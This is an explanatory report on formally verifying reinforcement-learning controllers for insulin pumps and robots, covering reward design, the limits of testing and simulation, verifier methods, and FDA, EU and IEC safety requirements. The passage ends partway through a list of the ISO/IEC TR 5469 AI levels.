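# Formal verification of reinforcement learning in healthcare and autonomous robotics: what safety requires and what can be proved

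## Why controllers learned by trial and error need more than testing

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program to make a series of decisions. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward based on what happens next, and gradually learns to choose actions that bring higher rewards. The method produced AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, and researchers now want to use it to set drug doses, steer surgical instruments and move robots among people. Formal verification uses mathematical techniques to prove that, within a stated model of its surroundings, a program cannot do certain harmful things. Engineers have long applied it to digital circuits and hand-written software. Learned controllers are harder to verify because they are usually neural networks. These consist of long lists of numerical weights, which a reviewer cannot read the way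 a programmer reads code.

### Rewards, policies and averages

In an insulin pump, for example, the controller is software that reads a glucose sensor every five minutes and decides how much insulin to inject. The state is everything relevant to that decision, including the current glucose level, its recent trend, the insulin still active from earlier doses, and the time since the last meal. The action is the dose. The designer chooses the reward, perhaps +1 for each hour in the healthy range and −100 for each dangerous low. The policy is the rule that maps what the controller observes to the action it takes, and training adjusts this rule. Training requires exploration, which means trying doses whose effects the controller has not yet learned.

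The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, and the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. That is why active insulin has to be part of the state: without it, a patient who took a large dose an hour ago would look the same to the controller as one who took none. Training searches for the policy π with the highest expected discounted return,

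J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number just below 1, gives later rewards slightly less weight. E stands for the average over everything that chance can vary, such as meals, exercise and sensor noise.

The safety problem comes from the E in the objective, which stands for expected value. Suppose a more aggressive dosing habit earns two extra points a day but raises the daily chance of dangerously low blood sugar by one in a hundred. If the penalty for such a low is 100 points, the expected penalty is 0.01 × 100 = 1 point, so training favours the aggressive habit. A penalty of 1,000 reverses that choice, but training would still favour a habit with the same gain and an added risk of one in a thousand, which lowers the expected score by only one point. If the penalty is large enough, the policy drifts towards withholding insulin,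 which harms the patient more slowly. Training may also fail to find the best policy. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a program trained with penalties can still take unsafe actions after training, when it uses only the actions it currently rates best.

A constrained Markov decision process gives harm its own account. The designer defines a cost c alongside the reward and asks for the highest return among policies that satisfy

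E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d,

where d is the cost the designer will tolerate. Comfort can no longer buy harm at a fixed price, which is a real improvement. But the constraint is still on an average. Leave discounting aside, count a cost of 1 for any day with a dangerous low, and set d at 0.01 per day. A policy that causes no lows on 99 days in 100, and a certain low on the hundredth because the patient exercised hard and skipped dinner, has an expected cost of exactly 0.01. It meets the constraint. So does a policy that spreads the same risk thinly over all days. A doctor would want to know which of the two was in the pump.

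### Why medicine and robotics are demanding

Clinical researchers have tried reinforcement learning mostly on repeated decisions of this kind. Frommeyer, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, reviewed studies from 2014 to 2024 and found them concentrated in endocrinology, critical care, oncology and behavioural health. They count the choice of reward among the main difficulties. The reward has to reflect survival, side effects, cost and quality of life, and a treatment that scores badly this month may be the right start to a longer course. Training therefore maximises the average of a reward that the designers had to guess at.

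Harm in healthcare and autonomous robotics is often irreversible. Nobody can withdraw injected insulin or undo a blow from a robot arm. A program can learn which moves are bad in a video game by making them many thousands of times, but no hospital or factory could allow it to learn that way on patients or passers-by. Developers therefore train the policy in simulators or on records of past treatment, so it has already learned how to act when it is first used around real people.

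The dangerous situations are also the ones with the least training data, and they have almost no effect on average performance over ordinary days. Frommeyer and colleagues note that a fifth of cancers diagnosed in the United States count as rare, and ask whether there are enough such patients to train on. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor performance outside the training conditions and vulnerability to deliberately altered inputs among the known weaknesses of neural-network policies.

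### How long a test would have to last

One could accept all this and still propose to test the finished policy until its record is convincing. The arithmetic is short. Let p be the chance of a dangerous failure in any one hour, and assume that hours are independent. The chance of n hours without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, a tester needs n large enough that so clean a record would turn up at most 5% of the time if the rate really were p:

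(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which for small p means np ≥ −ln 0.05 ≈ 3.

Zero failures in n hours thus give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate per hour, which statisticians call the rule of three. To show that a controller meets a target of one dangerous failure in 10 million hours, which is within the range that safety standards use, a tester needs 3 ÷ 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours without a failure, or about 3,400 years. A single failure during testing raises the requirement to about 47 million hours.

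In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test aircraft-grade software with a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. Waiting for one failure would take over a million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Testing would still take too long if bugs were found and fixed along the way. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the debugging histories of six programs and found that the last bug that had to be removed would alone take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the difficulty of demonstrating very high reliability by such tests was also recognised in the drafting of IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems.

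Fleets accumulate operating time quickly. Ten thousand pumps log 30 million hours in about four months, and self-driving cars have already driven on a very large scale. In 2016, when Google's fleet had 55 cars, RAND put the American traffic death rate at 1.09 per 100 million miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reported that to show with 95% confidence that it matched that rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Such a record is strong evidence about common events. An independent study of roughly 50 million of those miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

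The 271.3 million miles are too few to establish how often rare events occur. At an average of 25 miles an hour, they amount to about 11 million hours, roughly a third of the testing needed to demonstrate the 10-million-hour target. The software also changed over those miles. Thomas (2020) observes in *What do we know about software reliability?* that testers must start again after any change to the software, unless they have "enough formality" to show that the change cannot affect reliability. Retraining a neural network changes nearly every weight in it. Gathering evidence on the public or on patients also exposes them to the risk being measured.

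The quality of the records matters too. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied logs from a safety monitor that either lets a planned manoeuvre go ahead or intervenes. The monitor can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a hazard. If the log records only that a failure occurred, not which kind, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data cautiously. Some failures are also hard to label. When a car brakes and nothing happens, somebody has to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking. The same difficulty would arise whenever a nurse overrides a pump. Salako and Muhammad also acknowledge that the independence assumption behind such calculations is approximate at best, since each decision affects the situation in which the next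 is made.

### What simulation adds

Simulation seems a better way to avoid such long tests, especially in medicine. Butler and Finelli themselves made an exception for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time. If each test takes a tenth of a second, their million-year requirement falls to 32 years for a system that takes one input an hour and to 16 months for one that takes one a day. Many dosing decisions are that slow. A computer that simulates an hour of a patient's life in a hundredth of a second can simulate 30 million hours in three and a half days.

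Testing in a simulator measures the policy's failure rate on simulated patients. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) split the gap between simulated and real estimates of the failure rate into the sampling error in the simulation, the sampling error in the real data, and the simulator's bias. Running more simulations reduces only the first of these.

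They illustrate this with invented numbers. A car has 17 near misses in 500 real traffic scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but they get 83%. Doubling the simulated runs raises this to 91%, and they reach 95% only after improving the simulator. They then run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get a narrow interval for the simulator's failure rate, from 2.69% to 2.98%. The extra runs do not reduce the two-point tolerance between simulator and road.

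Near misses at 3% are frequent enough to check a simulator against, but failures at one in 10 million hours are too rare. As Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, a small real sample will usually contain no such failures, and a simulator that wrongly shows none will match it perfectly. For rare harm, trust in the simulator has to rest mainly on how well it models the physics or physiology.

### A model, a property and a proof

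In *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning*, Newcomb and Ochoa define formal verification as any rigorous mathematical method that reasons logically about a system's behaviour and gives theoretical guarantees that it satisfies specified formal properties. In practice, this requires a model of the system, a formal property and a proof that the model satisfies the property.

The model describes the system mathematically. For the pump, it combines the network, whose weights the developers know exactly, with an environment model, the equations for how glucose responds to insulin and food. Together they form the closed loop, in which each dose changes the next reading.

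The property states precisely what must always, never or only rarely happen, such as "glucose never falls below 54" or "always, if glucose is below 100, the dose is zero". "The pump should be safe" is too vague to be a property. Manganaris and colleagues describe temporal logic, a notation many researchers use that adds operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.

The proof then has to cover every case that the model allows, including the infinitely many that no one will ever test. A toy controller shows how this can work. Let the dose be

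max(0, 0.02 × (g − 120) − 0.5 × b),

with g the glucose reading in milligrams per decilitre and b the units of insulin still active. Consider all readings from 40 to 100 and all values of b from 0 to 10. The first term is then at most 0.02 × (100 − 120) = −0.4, and subtracting 0.5 × b can only lower it. The maximum of zero and a negative number is zero, so the dose is zero throughout the range. Two lines of arithmetic have settled an infinite number of inputs.

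A verifier is a program that automates this reasoning. It computes ranges like these for thousands of similar units, layer by layer. The computed ranges are usually wider than the true ones because the calculation ignores how the units depend on one another. If the wider range still satisfies the property, the property is proved. Otherwise, the verifier may find a counterexample, which is a specific input that violates the property, or it may finish without an answer. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved.

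The toy proof covers only the controller. It does not show that the patient's glucose stays above 54, because a dose given an hour earlier may still be lowering it. That property depends on the controller and patient together (the closed loop), so a proof of it is only as good as the equations that model the patient. Könighofer and colleagues likewise note that a guarantee for a robot does not cover anything relevant to safety that the model omits. A proof is therefore still subject to the simulator's bias, but it removes the sampling error and the need for 3,400 years of testing.

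### Failure searches and statistical guarantees

Two other kinds of result are often given the same name as proof. Falsification deliberately searches for a counterexample. It needs less computation than proof and works on much larger systems, and any failure it finds is certain to exist in the model. But, as Manganaris and colleagues stress, failing to find a counterexample does not guarantee that none exists.

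Deliberately searching for faults may not make a system safer than random testing does. Zhao and colleagues compare the two for a system with a single fault that causes failure in a fraction q of ordinary operation. If the fault is spread evenly over all types of scenario, and each deliberately chosen test has a chance d of revealing it, the deliberate search is better only when d exceeds q. Faults also differ greatly in how often they cause failures. In a classic study of IBM software, more than 60% of the faults would each have caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, so repairing one of them would make very little difference to users.

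A statistical guarantee comes from sampled runs and holds with a stated confidence. Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), whose method Newcomb and Ochoa summarise, score each simulated run by how close it came to breaking a rule. They calculate a high-confidence bound on the worst part of the distribution of scores and add a margin for the difference between the model and the real system, which plain testing lacks. But the rule of three also applies in a simulator, so a claim of at most one failure in 10 million runs still requires about 30 million runs without a failure.

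### The state of the research

Newcomb and Ochoa published their systematic review in February 2026. They searched four digital libraries for peer-reviewed work from 2020 to June 2025 that applied formal methods to machine learning in safety-critical settings, found 916 papers and kept 46. They sorted these into eight categories.

| Category | Studies | What the method does |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability and over-approximation | 12 | Computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from a given set of inputs |
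| Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) | 11 | Writes network and property as logical formulas; a solver finds a violation or shows that none exists |
| Model checking | 9 | Explores the states of a simplified model, or in some studies samples them |
| Runtime verification | 7 | Watches the running system for violations |
| Integer programming | 4 | Expresses the network and the property as linear constraints, some with whole-number variables |
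| Shielding | 1 | Checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones |
| Control barrier functions | 1 | Scores states so that some action always keeps the system in the safe set |
| Risk verification | 1 | Bounds the worst outcomes from sampled runs |

Half the studies fall into the first two categories, and most of those analyse a network without the system it controls. Some of the model-checking work and all of the risk verification are statistical, so not all 46 studies offer proofs. A proof may also cover only some of the states examined. Genin and colleagues (2021) studied a controller trained by reinforcement learning to avoid mid-air collisions. They divided the critical region of states into small cubes and checked each one, proving some safe and marking the others as potentially unsafe.

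Newcomb and Ochoa report fairly consistent gaps across the 46 studies they reviewed. The networks are small or medium-sized, the benchmarks are narrow, and few studies try their methods in real conditions. Nearly all verify a network after training and don't use the results to improve it. Many don't analyse computing time, and only seven explicitly discuss their own limitations. Manganaris and colleagues describe a related trade-off in robotics, where verifying richer properties generally limits scale and requires stronger assumptions about the robot and its surroundings.

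The largest groups in the review's list of applications are neural-network controllers, reinforcement learning policies and perception systems. The list has no medical entry, which the search method may partly explain. The search excluded preprints and required papers to mention testing or traditional verification as well as formal methods, which papers by and for medical engineers might not do.

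## What medical-device regulators ask of a treatment controller

The legal demands on a dosing policy depend first on whether its output goes to a clinician as advice or straight to a pump. In the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, some advisory software falls outside the legal definition of a device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* lists the conditions, including that the software must advise a health professional who can independently review the basis for the advice. A neural network that recommends a dose without giving reasons would have trouble meeting the review condition.

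Other advisory software counts as a device. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358* reproduces the regulation for programs that use continuous glucose monitor readings to recommend changes in insulin therapy. These programs are in Class II, the middle of FDA's three risk classes. Software that commands an insulin pump is also in Class II but has a separate regulation, 21 CFR 862.1356, which requires safe treatment even when the connection to the pump fails.

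A clinician has less chance to catch a bad dose before it reaches the patient when a controller delivers it automatically than when a device only recommends it. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns that people supervising automatic controllers may watch less closely, trust the output without checking it and lose the skill to take over. The device can also hide a patient's decline. If it keeps blood pressure steady by delivering more and more of a drug, the pressure alarm never sounds. If a manufacturer relies on the user to notice a danger and step in, FDA asks for user tests showing that this safeguard is adequate.

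An FDA discussion paper of August 2026 also treats a device's independence as a source of risk. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper places devices on two axes: how independently they act and how severe the harm from a wrong output would be. The FDA paper is about generative AI, so it would not cover a typical dosing policy.

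### Closed-loop control

FDA's 2023 guidance covers devices that measure a physiological variable and automatically adjust a treatment in response, such as anaesthesia machines, ventilators and insulin systems. Its recommendations are not binding, but manufacturers must still verify and validate the design. FDA defines verification as showing that the device meets its specifications, and validation as showing that the specified design meets users' needs. A formal proof can contribute only to verification. For example, it can show that a pump stays within a limit of 6 units, but not that 6 units is the right limit.

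FDA did not intend the document to give specific recommendations on machine learning. The document advises manufacturers to discuss a learned controller's design and test plan with the agency beforehand, through a feedback process called a Q-Submission. It does ask them to describe the model's architecture and training, how they divided the data between training and testing, and how well the patients in the data represent the intended users. If the policy was trained in a simulator, those patients are simulated with equations, so the manufacturer would have to justify using the simulator as a stand-in for the intended users.

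FDA generally expects the patient model used to design a controller to differ from the one used to evaluate it. The design model may be a simple one that captures only the basic response to a drug. The evaluation model may add other organs, other treatments and more variation between patients. This difference matters for proofs because simple equations are the easiest to verify but may leave out effects that the evaluation model includes. Manufacturers should also check a model's predictions against data that were not used to build it.

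Under the guidance, mathematical analysis can sometimes support a submission. FDA gives the example of phase and gain margins, which measure how much extra delay or amplification a linear feedback system can tolerate before it becomes unstable. The manufacturer should explain why the method suits the device, how its simplifying assumptions limit its ability to predict clinical performance, and how safety mechanisms would compensate. A formal proof fits this description, although FDA does not name it. The manufacturer would have to submit the proof with a plan for what the device does when the proof's assumptions fail.

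Proof could be especially useful for one of the suggested checks, an analysis showing that the device meets its specifications across all combinations of adjustable settings. Ten settings with ten values each give 10 billion combinations. At a hundred simulated runs a second, trying each combination once on a single simulated patient would take about three years. A verifier can treat each setting as a range and check all the combinations together, if the calculation is precise enough to reach an answer.

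### Automated insulin controllers

In 2019 Tandem Diabetes Care asked FDA to classify Control-IQ, its software for adjusting insulin delivery. New types of device start in Class III, the highest risk class, and need full premarket approval. FDA moved this type to Class II and attached "special controls", which its *Classification of the Interoperable Automated Glycemic Controller* (2022) added to the federal regulations as 21 CFR 862.1356. Later manufacturers must meet these controls, but they can use a lighter procedure, known as 510(k), by showing that their product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

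The FDA identified twelve risks and paired each with measures against it. For hidden software flaws, the measures include "robust software validation testing" and checks on communications and the other safeguards. The first measure against inappropriate drug delivery is clinical data. The data must represent the people and situations the manufacturer intends the device for, and the agency can require more data collection after the device goes on sale to watch for rare adverse events. The regulation does not mention formal proof, and a proof could not replace the clinical data.

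Some of the special controls nevertheless resemble properties that a verifier can check. For example, the controller must keep operating safely when it receives data outside the specified bounds. A tester can try individual cases, such as a glucose reading of −5, a reading of 10,000 and a missing value, but a proof can cover every reading outside the bounds once the manufacturer has defined "safely" precisely enough. The Omnipod 5 controller has a rule that could serve as a model. After 20 minutes without sensor data, it delivers no more than the preprogrammed basal insulin (the slow background supply), according to a clearance summary published by Innolitics.

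FDA cleared the Omnipod 5 algorithm under this regulation on 3 December 2025 (FDA, 2025) and Medtronic's low-glucose software two months later (FDA, *510(k) Clearance Letter*, 2026). Such letters give the device's name, regulation and class, but not how its maker designed or trained the controller. FDA also lists AI-enabled devices, but that category is much wider than reinforcement learning. These records do not show whether any authorised device contains a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

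### Updates and the draft guidance on AI

A manufacturer may want to retrain a controller as data accumulate, and a predetermined change control plan can allow this (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). FDA reviews the plan as part of the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the changes it covers without applying again for each one. FDA issued the final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The American Hospital Association's *FDA finalizes recommendations simplifying approval process for medical devices that use AI* lists the plan's three parts: the planned modifications; the methods for developing, validating and implementing them; and an assessment of their effects.

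An insulin company might plan to retrain its network every six months while keeping the inputs, outputs and dose limits unchanged. It could commit to releasing a new version only if a verifier proves that the retrained network stays within the dose limits. This would give the plan a clear acceptance test, provided that a verifier run that ends without an answer counts as a failure. Whether the verifier can repeat the proof for a changed network is a separate technical problem.

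The broader guidance on AI in devices is unfinished. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) is labeled "Draft" and "Not for implementation". It recommends what a marketing application should contain, including a description of the device, validation of its performance and a risk management plan, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. FDA missed its target of publishing the draft by September 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* put the final version on the agency's second-priority list. It moved to the top-priority list for fiscal 2027, according to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, so it was still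 a draft in October 2026.

### The technical standards

Regulators rely on international standards for much of the detail. In its closed-loop guidance, FDA recommends ISO 14971, which covers risk management for medical devices generally, and IEC 60601-1-10, which covers closed-loop controllers. A third standard, IEC 62304, covers the development and maintenance of medical software.

Under ISO 14971, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. The manufacturer identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, takes measures against them, and records all of this in a file. It also needs evidence that each measure is in the device and works. The file stays open after sale so that the manufacturer can use reports from users to correct the original estimates.

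IEC 62304 sorts software into three safety classes by the worst injury a failure could contribute to. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk of injury, Class B could contribute to a non-serious injury, and Class C to a serious injury or death. The manufacturer has to assume that the software will fail and may count only safeguards outside it, so a clean test record or a proof about the software does not lower its class, though an independent hardware limit on the dose might. An insulin controller without such a limit would normally be in Class C, which requires documented requirements, an architecture, a detailed design for each software unit, and tests of the units, their integration and the whole system. A detailed design for ordinary code explains what each part does, but nobody can write an equivalent explanation for the individual weights of a neural network, so the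 manufacturer has to rely more on evidence about how the network's outputs depend on its inputs.

IEC 60601-1-10 treats the device and patient as a closed loop. The manufacturer specifies how quickly the controlled variable should respond, how far it may overshoot its target and how close to the target it should settle. The manufacturer also analyses disturbances, such as meals or other drugs, and defines a fallback mode for when the controller detects a fault. The evidence consists of measured or simulated responses of the loop, along with records showing that the alarms, logs and fallback mode work. Any proof that overshoot stays within its limit would have to include equations describing the patient.

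### The European Union

A learned controller in the European Union comes under two laws. One is the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. It distinguishes advising on treatment from delivering it more sharply than the American insulin rules do. Under its Rule 11, software that informs treatment decisions is normally in Class IIa, but it is in Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and in Class III, the highest class, if they could cause death or irreversible harm. Rule 22 places closed-loop systems in Class III if their built-in diagnostic function largely determines the patient's treatment. For all these classes, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated by a member state, assesses the manufacturer's evidence, including risk management, software verification and validation, and a clinical evaluation, all of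 which are required.

The AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Device makers wanted to meet these through the medical-device rules alone, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the final compromise of May 2026 rejected that change. Both laws will therefore apply, except perhaps to a narrow group of low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves. A Class III treatment controller would not qualify.

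The AI Act's deadline for high-risk AI in medical devices is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, and the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). Some summaries of the law also give the date 2 December 2027, which applies to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

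The AI Act requires manufacturers to test high-risk systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they set in advance. A proof that a dose never exceeds a limit would give a stronger guarantee than meeting such a threshold, but only for that property. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act also has a counterpart to the American change control plan. If the manufacturer describes a change in advance and the original assessment covers it, the change does not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

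None of the rules or standards in the table requires or forbids a formal proof. The table shows where a manufacturer could use one.

| Rule or standard | Position on formal proof | What a proof could supply |
|---|---|---|
| FDA closed-loop guidance | Not named; analytical methods can support an application if their limits are stated | Behaviour across whole ranges of settings and modelled patients |
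| 21 CFR 862.1356 | Not mentioned | A safe response to every out-of-range input |
| FDA change control plan guidance | Not required; the manufacturer proposes its validation methods | A fixed pass mark for each retrained version |
| FDA draft guidance on AI | Not required; the draft is non-binding | Part of the performance validation |
| ISO 14971 | Not required | Evidence that a safeguard works |
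| IEC 62304 | Not required | Verification of a software unit against its requirements |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Not required | Limits on overshoot under modelled disturbances |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Not required | Part of the software verification |
| EU AI Act | Not required | Evidence of robustness within stated input ranges |

### Tracing a dose limit from hazard to evidence

FDA's special controls for insulin controllers include a traceability analysis, which must demonstrate that "all hazards are adequately controlled" and that the manufacturer has validated every control in the final design. For example, the analysis would link the claim that a controller never exceeds a dose limit to the hazard that the limit controls and to the limit's validation in the final design. These links can later form part of a safety case, the structured argument that a device is acceptably safe.

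Suppose the controller chooses a dose every five minutes. The hazard is too much insulin, which can lower blood sugar enough to cause seizures or death. The network might output a huge dose, or several moderate doses might accumulate before the earlier ones take effect. To prevent both, the manufacturer requires that no single dose exceed 0.5 units and that no dose raise the insulin still active in the body above 6 units. These figures are invented for this example. The FDA suggests both kinds of limit, including limits on what the device has delivered "but the body has not yet responded to".

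The manufacturer can meet the requirements by placing a limiter between the network and the pump. If n is the dose that the network proposes and b is the insulin still active, the controller commands

u = max(0, min(n, 0.5, 6 − b)).

If u is zero, the controller adds no insulin and breaks neither requirement. If u is above zero, it equals the minimum in the formula, so it cannot be larger than any of the three terms. Therefore u ≤ 0.5 and u ≤ 6 − b, which means that b + u ≤ 6. This holds for any n, so the proof doesn't require analysing the network. For example, when 5.7 units are active and the network proposes 0.8, the patient gets 0.3.

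The requirement would be false if it were worded as "active insulin never exceeds 6 units," because the patient might inject 8 units by hand. The limiter would then command zero insulin, but it could not remove what was already in the body.

The proof is about a formula, so the manufacturer needs further evidence that it applies to a patient. The manufacturer has to show, through tests or code verification, that the finished program implements the formula even when the network outputs an invalid number, which the minimum and maximum functions in some programming languages return unchanged.

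The value of b is also an estimate, calculated from past doses and an assumed rate at which the body uses insulin. In a patient who uses it more slowly, the estimate might be 5.7 units when 6.5 are active, and the limiter would still allow another 0.3. If clinical data show that the true amount is never more than 15% above the estimate, the manufacturer can replace the 6 in the formula with 5.2. The true total after any dose is then at most 1.15 × 5.2 = 5.98 units. The guarantee now depends on the 15% figure, which has to come from measurements on patients.

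The pump may not deliver exactly what the controller commands. Suppose it delivers 0.3 units but its confirmation is lost, and the controller sends the command again. The patient gets 0.6 units even though each command respected the limit. The manufacturer could number the commands and make the pump reject repeats. A model checker could then examine every possible sequence of delayed or lost messages. The FDA would still require test results showing that the device handles and logs commands correctly when the connection is lost.

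Whether 6 units is a safe limit is a clinical question, and the answer will differ between a large adult and a small child. The limit also does not protect against too little insulin. A controller that always commanded zero insulin would satisfy both requirements, but a patient who depended on it could develop ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The regulation requires the labelling to describe how often severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis each occurred in the clinical study.

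## What robot safety law and standards ask of a learned controller

Robot makers also trace each hazard to a safeguard and to evidence that the safeguard works. Their standards also limit how often the safeguard may fail dangerously. There is no accepted way to establish that rate for a neural network, so makers usually keep the learned policy out of the safeguard. That works for a robot arm with brakes but not for a humanoid, which falls over when its power goes off.

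### Failure rates for safety functions

*Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026) defines functional safety as the safety that active systems achieve by using electrical, electronic or programmable technology to respond to hazardous situations. This definition includes a scanner that stops a robot when someone approaches, but not a fence around the robot.

Under IEC 61508, the general standard, engineers start by identifying hazards. They might find that a moving arm could crush a worker against a table, and define a safety function that stops the arm if a person comes within 1.5 metres. They then use a risk analysis to determine how reliable this function must be, and express the result as one of four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4. The level applies only to this function, including its scanner, logic and brakes, not to the whole robot.

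If the function has to act more than once a year, or runs continuously, each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to protect anyone. Machinery makers can choose between IEC 62061, which closely follows IEC 61508, and the older ISO 13849, which uses performance levels from a to e.

| Dangerous failures per hour | Upper limit, for one machine running nonstop | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
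|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | One in 11,400 years | SIL 4 | – |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | One in 1,140 years | SIL 3 | e |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | One in 114 years | SIL 2 | d |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | One in 38 years | SIL 1 | c |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | One in 11 years | SIL 1 | b |
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | One in 14 months | – | a |

The target of one failure in 10 million hours, which would take 3,400 years to demonstrate by testing, is the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. Both levels still allow failures in a large fleet. Ten thousand arms running nonstop log 87.6 million hours a year, so they could have about 88 dangerous failures a year at the highest failure rate SIL 2 allows. A failure hurts someone only if a person needs the protection before a technician or a self-test finds the fault.

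The hourly rates suit hardware, such as relays and sensors, that breaks at random. Software fails every time its inputs reach a particular mistake in the design, which engineers call a systematic failure. Lundteigen notes that the calculated rates do not cover all types of failure. IEC 61508 therefore deals with software mainly by prescribing how to develop it, with stricter techniques at higher levels. A program qualifies for SIL 3 based on how its developers specified, wrote and checked it, not on a measured failure rate.

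### Formal methods and AI in IEC 61508

Part 3 of the standard grades software techniques for each level. It makes no recommendation about formal proof at SIL 1, recommends it at SIL 2 and SIL 3, and highly recommends it at SIL 4. A developer must justify leaving out a highly recommended technique. Formal proof has had a recognised place in functional safety for decades, although it is not compulsory at any level.

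The same tables have an entry for artificial intelligence. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets it as a recommendation against AI at SIL 2 and above, because AI may make software less predictable, harder to understand and harder to test. At SIL 1 the entry is neutral, according to *AI at work* (2021).

The entry covers only fault correction, in which an AI program responds to a fault by reconfiguring the control system while it is running. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) points out that this would make the control system unpredictable. A policy that engineers train once and then freeze does not reconfigure the system, so the entry does not strictly apply to it, although the concerns about understanding and testing still do.

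A more basic problem is that the prescribed techniques control the development process, while a network's behaviour comes from training. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) argues that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it will learn. Flawless training code can still produce a dangerous policy. The paper extends this criticism to formal methods, arguing that they must also cover where the training data came from. This is a fair objection to proofs about the design or the training code, but a weaker one to a verifier that analyses the finished weights, because the weights are what the network has learned.

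Engineers once had similar doubts about all software. Until the 1980s, safety systems used electromechanical relays. Lundteigen recounts that many specialists distrusted programmable controllers because their logic was less transparent, faults could stay hidden for long periods, and changes could introduce new faults. IEC 61508, first published in 1998, came out of the effort to use these controllers safely. Engineers have not yet reached an equivalent agreement on neural networks.

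### Keeping the policy outside the safety function

A manufacturer can avoid the problem by using the learned policy only for the robot's task and a conventional device to protect people. Suppose a policy moves a robot arm that packs boxes, and a certified laser scanner monitors the floor around the arm. When the scanner detects a person, a safety controller cuts power to the motors, and spring-loaded brakes hold the joints in place. The policy cannot prevent the stop, because its commands have no effect without power.

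The manufacturer then needs a SIL or performance level for the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes, but not for the network. This argument resembles the one for the insulin limiter, which holds for any dose the network proposes. The robot argument also depends on the detection zone being large enough for the arm to stop before the person reaches it.

The policy can still affect safety by changing how often the stop is needed. IEC 61508 rates a safety function that is needed no more than once a year by its probability of failing on each demand. In Lundteigen's example, a function fails once in 200 demands and faces one demand a year, so a hazardous event occurs about once in 200 years. If a retrained policy caused a demand every month, there would be 12 ÷ 200 = 0.06 hazardous events a year, or about one every 17 years. The manufacturer would also have to reassess the function, because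 the standard rates functions used that often by their failure rate per hour.

ISO and IEC, the two international bodies behind these standards, address such cases in a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which gives guidance and sets no requirements. Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition. The report grades each use of AI by its relation to the safety function:

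- **Level A:** the AI is part of the safety-related system. A network that detects people and triggers the stop belongs here.
- **Level B:** engineers use the AI only while developing the system.
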